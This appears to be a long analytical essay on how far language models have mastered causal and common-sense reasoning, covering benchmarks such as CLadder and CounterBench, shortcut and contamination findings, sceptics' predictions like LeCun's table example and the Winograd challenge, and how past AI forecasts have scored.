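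The least restricted test is WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions that Wang, Du and colleagues gathered from websites about alternative history and strange hypotheticals for *The Illusion of What If* (2026). One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. Each model answers with an essay. GPT-5.4 then breaks the essay into causal links, checks whether the text supports each link, and marks the essay against a list of points a good answer should cover. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, and the other five models scored between 52 and 59.

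The score of 64.6 from Wang and colleagues measures how coherent and complete an explanation is, not how much of it is true, so a well-argued but false essay could score well. No available data could establish what a world without smartphones would look like. Their main comparison also includes no essays by people, so we cannot tell whether a historian would score 60 or 90. The types of failure are more informative than the score. About half of GPT-5.5's weaker essays jumped from the premise to a distant consequence without the steps between, and about one in seven drifted away from the premise.

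### How a classifier scored 87% without causal reasoning

All these tests measure causal reasoning only if a system that answers correctly has reasoned about causes. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, challenged that assumption for CLadder, one of the most popular tests of formal causal reasoning. The CLadder program picks a causal graph, a story and some probabilities, turns them into a yes-or-no question, and calculates the answer. Its questions cover all three rungs. Early language models scored slightly above chance, but current ones that reason before answering often score above 90%.

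Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. These included each question's length, the first two probabilities in it, and whether it contained words such as "increase" or "not". The forest was given no information about the causal graph, but it answered 87% of new questions correctly.

One of its shortcuts works on questions about a treatment's average effect. A question in CLadder's style might describe the earlier hospital, give recovery rates without and with the drug of 0.80 and 0.90 for mild cases and 0.40 and 0.50 for severe ones, and ask whether giving everyone the drug will increase the chance of recovery. A causal reasoner calculates overall rates of 0.60 without the drug and 0.70 with it, and answers yes. The shortcut is to compare only the first two numbers and answer yes because 0.90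 is more than 0.80, or no if the question says "decrease".

Suppose instead that the drug cuts the recovery rate of severe cases from 0.40 to 0.20. The overall rate falls from 0.60 to 0.55, so the correct answer is no, but the shortcut of comparing the first two numbers still gives yes. Clarke and colleagues found that this shortcut gives the right answer almost every time, even in questions with seven probabilities, so CLadder must rarely produce cases like this one.

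Another shortcut works without the numbers, on CLadder's questions about collider bias. An example of this bias is that talent and good looks might both help an actor become famous, so the two are correlated among famous actors although neither affects the other. The correct answer to CLadder's questions is always that one thing does not affect the other, so whether it is yes or no depends only on how the question is worded. The program displays a correlation but never uses it to calculate the answer.

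CLadder has been public since 2023, so later models may have been trained on its questions, a problem known as contamination. Generating new questions does not solve this, because they contain the same patterns. Four open models that scored between 52% and 64% before training on CLadder-style examples all passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. CausalDS may later face the same problem, since its program is also public.

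Clarke and colleagues then removed parts of the questions. Without the background and the causal graph, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A model can often infer the graph from the numbers in the question, so this small drop is weak evidence that the models ignore causal structure. For example, if a question gives recovery rates by severity and the share of severe patients, the intended calculation is obvious without a diagram. When the probabilities were removed too, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. General knowledge could explain some of that, because a model can guess that a medicine helps. A careful reasoner would have replied that these questions had no answer, but CLadder accepts only yes or no.

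The scores for separate types of question do not all fit the idea that the models use shortcuts.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, answering at once | GPT-5.5, reasoning first | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
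| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% of the collider bias questions right, even though they have the easiest shortcut of all. If it had learned CLadder's patterns from its training data, it should have learned that one. On deterministic counterfactuals, which resemble Pearl's firing squad puzzle, the forest did no better than chance, while both models scored above 93%. For now, ordinary logical reasoning is the better explanation for these answers, especially as GPT-5.5 improved by 24 points when it reasoned first. But Clarke and colleagues may have missed a shortcut.

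Clarke and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. GPT-5.2 always answered one rung-one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On questions of that kind, GPT-5.2 scored 75% when it answered immediately and 99% when it reasoned first, so the problem may mostly affect immediate answers.

CLadder's overall score is therefore a poor measure of progress. It has risen since 2023 both because models reason better and because they have been exposed to the test, so a forecaster who extended the curve would not know which of the two they were predicting.

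### Does CounterBench reveal weak models or a faulty test?

To see whether success on CLadder carries over to another test, Clarke and colleagues gave several models *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,200 counterfactual questions that use invented words, so that models cannot rely on what they already know. A simple question states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, and then asks whether Y would occur without X. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even when it reasoned before answering.

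CounterBench scores are flat from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Weak reasoning does not seem to explain this, because stronger models or more thinking should then raise the scores, as they did on CLadder's counterfactuals. Half the correct answers on CounterBench are yes and half are no, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. In the original tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o mini always gave the same answer on four of the five types of question.

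The prompt made a large difference. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% when told to set out the causal graph and work through it, and 89.4% with worked examples and a detailed procedure. GPT-5.5 is a much newer model, so it can very probably do this too.

Worked examples may help because they show a convention as well as a method. In ordinary English, "smoke causes the alarm to sound" does not mean that only smoke can set it off, because somebody might press the test button. But the answers to many CounterBench questions cannot be determined from the information given unless the reader assumes that each event happens exactly when its listed causes do, and a model limited to yes or no cannot point this out. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, but they had first received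 guidelines and practice examples and discussed the standards together.

The CounterBench answer key may also contain errors. Chen and colleagues give four complete samples in their overview of the question types, and the answer to all four is no under this convention. Half of the full set has the answer yes, so the other questions must differ in some way that the samples do not show. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so surface features predict many of its answers too. The students' high scores suggest that the key at least follows the guidelines consistently, but ruling out errors would require recalculating the answers.

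The chance-level results are therefore better evidence that the prompt or the test was faulty than that the models can't reason about counterfactuals. They do show that the models failed to guess an unstated convention.

### Finding causes by acting

The tests so far supply either the causal structure or a story that implies it. In CausaLab, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an agent has to discover the structure itself. It studies crystals with properties such as temperature and radiation, which influence each other and the crystal's frequency according to hidden equations. The agent sees some earlier measurements, changes one property at a time on a test crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations. It also has to write down which properties it thinks influence which. The equations are new each time, so the agent can't answer from memory.

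Yang and colleagues score the proposed causal links with F1, which is 1 for a perfect set and falls with every missing or false link. For example, an agent that proposes nine links when there are eight, and gets four right, scores 0.47. GPT-5.2 also scored 0.47 on systems of six variables when it had only earlier measurements to go on, although it predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time. When it could also experiment, its F1 score rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.

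A model can predict the frequency accurately without identifying the right causes because this prediction is a rung-one task. In most of these systems, the frequency is a weighted sum of the other properties, with fixed weights. For a system with five other properties, six sufficiently varied measurements are enough to work out the weights, regardless of which properties influence which. Mistakes about the causes would matter only if somebody changed one of the properties.

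The agents also stopped too early. With four variables they could run twelve experiments, but they typically ran about half that many, whether they succeeded or failed. The agents that failed had often proposed equations that contradicted their own measurements. Adding an instruction to check the equations against the data raised the success rate of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, from 48% to 60%. Giving GPT-5 mini the results of well-chosen experiments, instead of letting it choose its own, raised its success rate to 90% but made the causal links it proposed less accurate, so the supplied results helped it predict but not find causes.

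*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, September 2026) compared language models with older software on a similar task. A standard statistical algorithm, combined with a simple rule for choosing experiments, had an F1 score of 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for random guessing. The language models proposed too many causal links, while the algorithm proposed few and was usually right about them. When given statistical tools, the models often abstained more instead of experimenting better. Deb and colleagues describe the results as a check on the benchmark itself, which still needs adjustment because random guessing does so well.

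Both tests are much easier than doing science. CausaLab has at most seven variables and gives the agent a list of them. But these models are all older than GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than GPT-5.5 on CausalDS.

### Which of the three abilities the scores support

The results favour the researchers who think general causal reasoning is near, if that means answering causal questions put in words. On both CausalDS exams, GPT-6 Astra passed more than 90% of the tasks graded right or wrong, including tasks where it had to abstain. Models that reason before answering can also follow the logic of a counterfactual when the question states the rules. The remaining faults, such as giving ranges that are too narrow and adding details that a passage does not support, look more like unreliability than a missing method. However, these questions come with a short list of relevant variables, so the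 scores do not show that a system would do as well on a messy problem in an unfamiliar field.

The evidence on finding causes by experiment is closer to Pearl's view. Even when experiments were easy to run and there were only a handful of known variables, agents stopped early and proposed links that did not exist. A forecaster could therefore say that AI has nearly mastered causal questions posed in words and still not expect an automated scientist until the 2030s. But adding one instruction to check the equations improved results, which suggests that part of this weakness is a habit developers may be able to train away without a breakthrough.

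The scores are weakest as evidence of whether a system holds an internal causal model, because a correct answer can also come from a remembered text or a shortcut. None of these tests covers the range of changes that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires before an observer can infer such a model from behaviour. CausaLab comes closest to testing for one directly, since the agent has to write its model down. In that test, GPT-5.2 often made the right prediction but identified the wrong causes.

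## What experts predicted about common-sense and causal reasoning, and what happened

The high scores of 2026 would have surprised several researchers who, a few years earlier, had said that language models would never learn certain things. Most of their predictions were about common sense, which overlaps with causal reasoning. For example, knowing that a cup falls when you take away the table means knowing the effect of an action. Few of the predictions came with a date. Ford's interviewees for *Architects of Intelligence* included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Marcus and Joshua Tenenbaum, who study human cognition, but any dates these four gave are anonymous. Specific examples of what machines could not do are easier to check.

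### An object on a table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known example in an interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* around the start of 2022. Everybody knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so a machine trained only on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

GPT-4 could answer the question in 2023, and current models answer it easily. The first ChatGPT models had learned from text alone and could often answer questions of this kind too, which weakens a possible objection from LeCun that recent models also learn from pictures.

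His mistake was probably to assume that a text must state a fact for a system to learn it. Writers rarely mention that objects move with tables, but they often describe trays, trolleys and trains, and a system can predict those descriptions better if it gets the physics right. Physics textbooks also give the exact condition. Friction can accelerate an object by at most μg, where μ measures how well the two surfaces grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.4, the object moves with the table until the table accelerates at more than about 3.9 metres per second squared, and then it slides, which is how the tablecloth trick works. Asking when the object gets left behind would have been a better test of causal understanding.

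Models that could state such facts did not always apply them. In 2024, Freethink published a question in which a man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and then counts the vegetables still on it. The correct answer is zero, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally answered one or two. The question includes distracting details, such as whether a tomato is a vegetable, which apparently led the models to give answers that did not account for gravity.

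LeCun expected machines to get physical common sense by learning to predict video, and thought they would need to take actions to learn causal models. But he told the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that learning from video had turned out to be much harder than learning from text. A model built with the method he had ruled out answered his question before learning from video was working well.

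He still holds his broader view. Gizmodo quotes him as saying language models completely lack an understanding of the physical world, and Citi Newsroom reports his remark that AI can pass the bar exam but can't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns in minutes. The dishwasher remark is a reasonable point about robots, but it doesn't make the table example correct, because that example was about whether a machine could learn a fact.

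### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, and two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped to create it. Each item contains an ambiguous pronoun, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the machine has to identify what the pronoun refers to. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A simple rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right for one version and wrong for the other, so it scores 50%. People choose correctly because they know what can prevent one thing from fitting inside another, which is causal knowledge.

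The designers thought that any score clearly above 50% would show some understanding, and that a machine would need close to 100% to claim human ability. For years no system came close to 100%. In a 2016 competition, the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. The first system to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Vid Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people. A forecaster extrapolating from earlier scores in 2018 would have predicted many more years of failure.

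Researchers then disagreed about what the successful systems had learned. Some of the sentences were too easy because a system could answer them from word associations alone. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and a system can answer correctly just because "roof" and "repaired" often occur together. An earlier check had found 37 such sentences among the standard 273, too few to explain the best system's score. Even if it got all 37 right by association, it must also have got about 209 of the other 236 right (89%).

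Another group raised a more serious objection in 2021. They changed the task format, training and scoring to remove possible shortcuts, and the models performed significantly worse. Kocijan and colleagues accept that the challenge failed as a measure of common sense. They had assumed that machines would need common-sense knowledge to interpret pronouns because people do.

Other researchers had said the same thing long before any machine succeeded, which suggests it wasn't just an excuse. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Two months later, Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably find a way to solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

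Much of their list of tasks that AI still did badly in 2022 is now out of date, which makes it the weaker part of their case. Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing the challenge with broader tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both routinely. In the CausalDS exams, for example, they read an unfamiliar story and wrote programs to analyse its data. The Winograd result did not show that machines had these wider abilities in 2019, but they acquired them within a few years.

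DARPA, the US military's research agency, also funded work on common sense. Kocijan and colleagues list three of its programmes, including Causal Exploration and Machine Common Sense. Machine Common Sense, announced in 2018, aimed to build systems that learn about objects, people and places from experience, as infants do, and systems that learn common-sense knowledge by reading the web. Four years later, Kocijan and colleagues still called common sense one of the major challenges facing AI. Most of the progress on common-sense questions has come from companies training language models, an approach much like DARPA's plan to have systems read the web, but on a far larger scale.

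### Marcus's questions and bets

Marcus, a co-author of the Winograd history, has also tested language models himself. Marcus, in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, recalls posting a series of GPT-2's mistakes in autumn 2019. LeCun replied that the mistakes were only about mathematics, which nobody had trained GPT-2 to do. Marcus answered that the real problem was that language models had no robust model of how events unfold, and he still holds this view. (LeCun's table example, about two years later, made much the same point.)

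In January 2020 Marcus published a longer set of questions, including one about counting trophies on a table. He concluded that GPT-2 had been a fair test of whether a machine could learn to use language properly from text alone, and that the idea had failed. The blog post *My Bet* later tested an advanced version of GPT-3 on the same questions, along with a similar question for each in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. GPT-3 did much better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 eventually answered all of the post's questions correctly. So GPT-2's mistakes were not evidence of a permanent limit. But OpenAI had also changed its training methods by then, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

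Sceptics often expect a system to learn a published example but fail on others like it. In 2023 Jessica Taylor considered a puzzle that requires a sequence of 20 words with certain repetitions. She thought that by 2025 AI might solve that puzzle but would probably fail on some similar puzzle that people find easy. *2025 in AI predictions* records that she later judged this prediction false, because she had underestimated models that reason before answering.

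In Communications of the ACM, Marcus also cited a newer example, an Apple study in which reasoning models failed at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. A model that makes a mistake somewhere in those moves may still understand the puzzle, since most people who know the method would make one too.

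Marcus's bets are more informative because they set a deadline. Marcus (2022) describes drafting a $100,000 bet against Elon Musk's claims about the future of AI. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he has since offered Musk a million-dollar bet twice and had no reply.

In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Gary Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Taken at face value, those odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. An undated snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance.

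Several of the tasks require causal reasoning. Explaining the plot of a new film requires saying why the characters act as they do, and mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours requires learning what each action causes. The list also includes a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. But by Marcus and Brundage's description, an ordinary adult could do only four of the tasks, two need an expert, and the other four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do, such as writing a book that could win a Pulitzer prize. Brundage needs at least two of those last four to win, so he could lose to Marcus, a critic of AI, even if machines had all the common sense of an ordinary adult.

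The bet is still open. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct and thought AI could perhaps pass one of them, the reading task. In the year since that assessment, AI has improved a great deal, especially in mathematics. One task is to translate published proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage have made it easier by limiting it to 20 papers that rely mostly on results already in the computer's library.

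### Promises that came too early

Optimists have usually been wrong about dates. The oldest example is Cyc, a project from the 1980s that tried to produce common sense by writing down the facts everybody knows. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people had been attempting this for 30 years and that it was "basically hopeless". He also said that five years earlier some people, including several at DeepMind, had underestimated how hard human-level AI would be, but had since changed their minds.

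"The Winograd Schema Challenge" was too optimistic in a different way. It predicted that once a machine could pass the test, researchers would be able to build agents capable of tasks that only people could do. A machine passed in 2019 with a score of 90%, but no such agents followed at the time. Someone who shared this belief and correctly predicted the year of the pass would still have expected common sense several years too early.

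Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* calls this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. In August 2026, Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. That would include answering causal questions from data, but not running physical experiments. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus told an audience in 2025 that he had been hearing for 25 years that a solution needed only another year and a little more data.

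Most of the forecasts for 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* turned out too optimistic, although people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish short-term forecasts. Few predictions about causal reasoning specify a date, and the period covered by Pearl's 2018 estimate has not yet ended.

These cases suggest that sceptics predict more accurately when they give a deadline than when they say "never". Marcus was wrong about what larger language models would learn, but right about what they would not do by the end of 2025. But the sample is small, and people have picked out the most embarrassing examples. Hardly anybody writes about a critic who said that AI could not do something and is still right five years later.

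### When "it doesn't really understand" is a fair reply

When a machine solves a problem that critics had used to show its limits, they often reply that it succeeded without understanding. Hofstadter's reply was fair because he said in advance that a machine could pass the Winograd challenge without understanding. The reply is also fair when somebody can show the shortcut, as Clarke and colleagues did when a simple classifier scored 87% on a causal reasoning test. It is fair, too, when a small change makes the system fail, as the upside-down plate did in 2024, but only until a later system handles the change.

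It would not be a fair defence of LeCun's table example. He said a machine trained on text would never learn that the object moves with the table. A machine that reliably gives the right answer has learned this, even if it lacks other abilities.

Some replies are harder to judge. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, acknowledge that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics, but argue that such results are only an increasingly sophisticated approximation of intelligence. If no performance could ever count as real intelligence, there would be nothing to forecast. But they also give a testable standard, which is flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. This was part of what AGI originally meant, so it is not a new requirement.

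They complain that other people have made AGI easier to reach by redefining it as high benchmark scores or economically useful work. For example, R&D World reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had already arrived, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero.

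The simplest way to keep people from raising or lowering the standard later is to agree beforehand on what would meet it. Marcus and Brundage agreed in writing that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If Brundage wins, Marcus could still say that machines understand nothing, but he would have to explain why he had accepted that test.

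## How forecasts of other AI milestones have fared

Few of the predictions about common sense came with a date. For other AI milestones, people have been giving years and probabilities since 1950, and we can now score many of these forecasts. Early forecasters expected human-level AI too soon. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and in mathematics, while some of the best-known people in AI have expected its effects on people's work too soon.

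### Early dates for human-level AI

Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that by 2000 machines would pass his conversation test about 30% of the time, but they did not. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the results: 18% chose 20 years or less, 19% chose 50 years, and 25% chose more than 50. The published figures do not account for the rest. The first two groups were wrong, because no such computer existed in 1992 or 2022.

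At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. These cautious answers were the most common, and they have held up so far. The optimists are better remembered, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons why published dates lean early: optimistic people are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

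In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions that two other researchers had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year for a 50% chance if it gave one, and the median if several experts had answered together. When a prediction covered only a superintelligent or a partly capable machine, he used its date unchanged.

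The predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular sayings about these predictions. The first is that experts always predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, soon enough to save them. This is false, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The data fit the second saying better, that AI is always about 20 years away. Of 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else.

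That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they used recorded how each prediction had been justified, not who had made it. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake. When Armstrong regrouped the dates by type of person, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

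Even the corrected figures do not show who was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. Every prediction that had come due by then was wrong, and nobody could yet score the rest. The clustering is more informative, because people who say "20 years" in every decade are not responding to evidence, even if one of their forecasts eventually proves correct.

Müller and Bostrom also asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 which lines of research might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Fewer chose artificial neural networks (40%) or large datasets (36%), the two main ingredients of today's language models. Bayesian networks, which Pearl developed in the 1980s, came last with 2.6%. Nobody can fully score these answers until human-level AI exists, but the experts did not foresee that neural networks would soon dominate their field.

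### Thirty-two tasks, graded in 2023

Forecasts for single tasks can be checked sooner. The 352 researchers in the 2016 survey gave dates for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that the median forecast was too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. The researchers had been almost sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

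Five of the six tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing a simple sorting program. Laundry and several video games were overdue. Alexander was most impressed that the 2016 researchers' median answer for when AI would write a good high-school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right by his grading. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves instead and published a forecast of 9.6 years, or early 2026, which would be about three years too late by the same grading.

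AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, and those forecasts were much less accurate. AI achieved nine of the tasks earlier than the median forecast and none later, and eight of the nine came before the start of the respondents' 90% range. AI had achieved some of these tasks before the survey. A program had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents also put five tasks between four and ten years away that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey. They might have suspected a trick in the questions about past events, but that would not explain their answers on these five.

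Alexander suspects that researchers base their forecasts on how hard a task sounds, giving about three years for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. In 2016, five to ten years happened to be right for many medium tasks. Six years later, respondents gave much the same answers, which put the typical forecast date three years later than before and proved far too late. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. In both surveys, they expected Angry Birds to be among the very first.

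These grades depend on when Alexander and two other judges decided that AI had achieved something, and a stricter judge might reject some of the successes they credited to ChatGPT. The answers are also too old to show which tasks AI has yet to achieve.

### The gold medal that forecasters gave 2.3%

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people with opposing views tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Four of the 38 were about AI test results, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

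| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. The experts put nearly four times as much probability on the medal, but their score is only slightly better because both groups thought it very unlikely.

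The same participants were far too optimistic about green technology, so excessive caution about new technology in general does not explain these errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

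Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a formula that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change. These formulas had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend formula. These results fit those of Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a study of five older cases, which concluded that models do better than expert judgement.

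### One year ahead

Forecasts for a single year have been much more accurate. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI developments, asked 421 forecasters what would happen in AI by the end of that year. It recruited them through social media and a newsletter, so they were unusually interested in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

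| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
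| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The combined median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was very close to the result, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this was already higher than the median earlier forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those who answered after it were about 10 points too high, so the combined median fell between the two groups' forecasts.

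The benchmark forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where some forecasters had assumed that companies would not want to publish high scores on a hacking test. Forecasters were somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified because they reasoned that AI companies were working hard to raise this particular score. The companies were doing so, and Epoch AI's reviewer found it slightly puzzling that the scores did not rise further.

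Revenue was almost twice the forecast. This was partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. These ranges contained it about 80% of the time for most of the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

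### Todd's scores for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared how several groups' AI forecasts had fared over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress even more than the experts had, and that the public had also expected some of the slowest progress. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "in six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have done well.

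Todd also scores his own forecasts. In August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that forecasts for the test's hard questions varied widely, but even among superforecasters, only a quarter expected AI to score 60% or more by 2030.

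One mistake Todd admits is expecting a score to rise by a fixed number of points when it may be doubling. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has gained two points, but it has also doubled. After three more steps, it will be 10% if it keeps gaining two points and 32% if it keeps doubling. A score cannot double indefinitely, but it is difficult to know when it will level off.

His other forecasts were better. Like most forecasters, he estimated that AI would assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which was within his range. He and most others also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. He may have been too optimistic in expecting the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, a figure the two companies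 had passed by July.

This scorecard has limitations. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the finding that people underestimate AI supports a view he already held. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he counts his revenue forecast as within his range although the year it covers has not ended. But the benchmark results are public, and both of the clear misses he reports were his own forecasts, which erred in the same direction as everyone else's.

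The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a very rapid takeoff, which many people considered extreme, proved more accurate than the experts' median forecast. The group expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Todd cites the group's own estimate that events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

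### A famous problem by 2054

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The question gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them.

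According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a second important open problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds more. The researchers had expected to wait about 29 years, but seem to have waited less than two.

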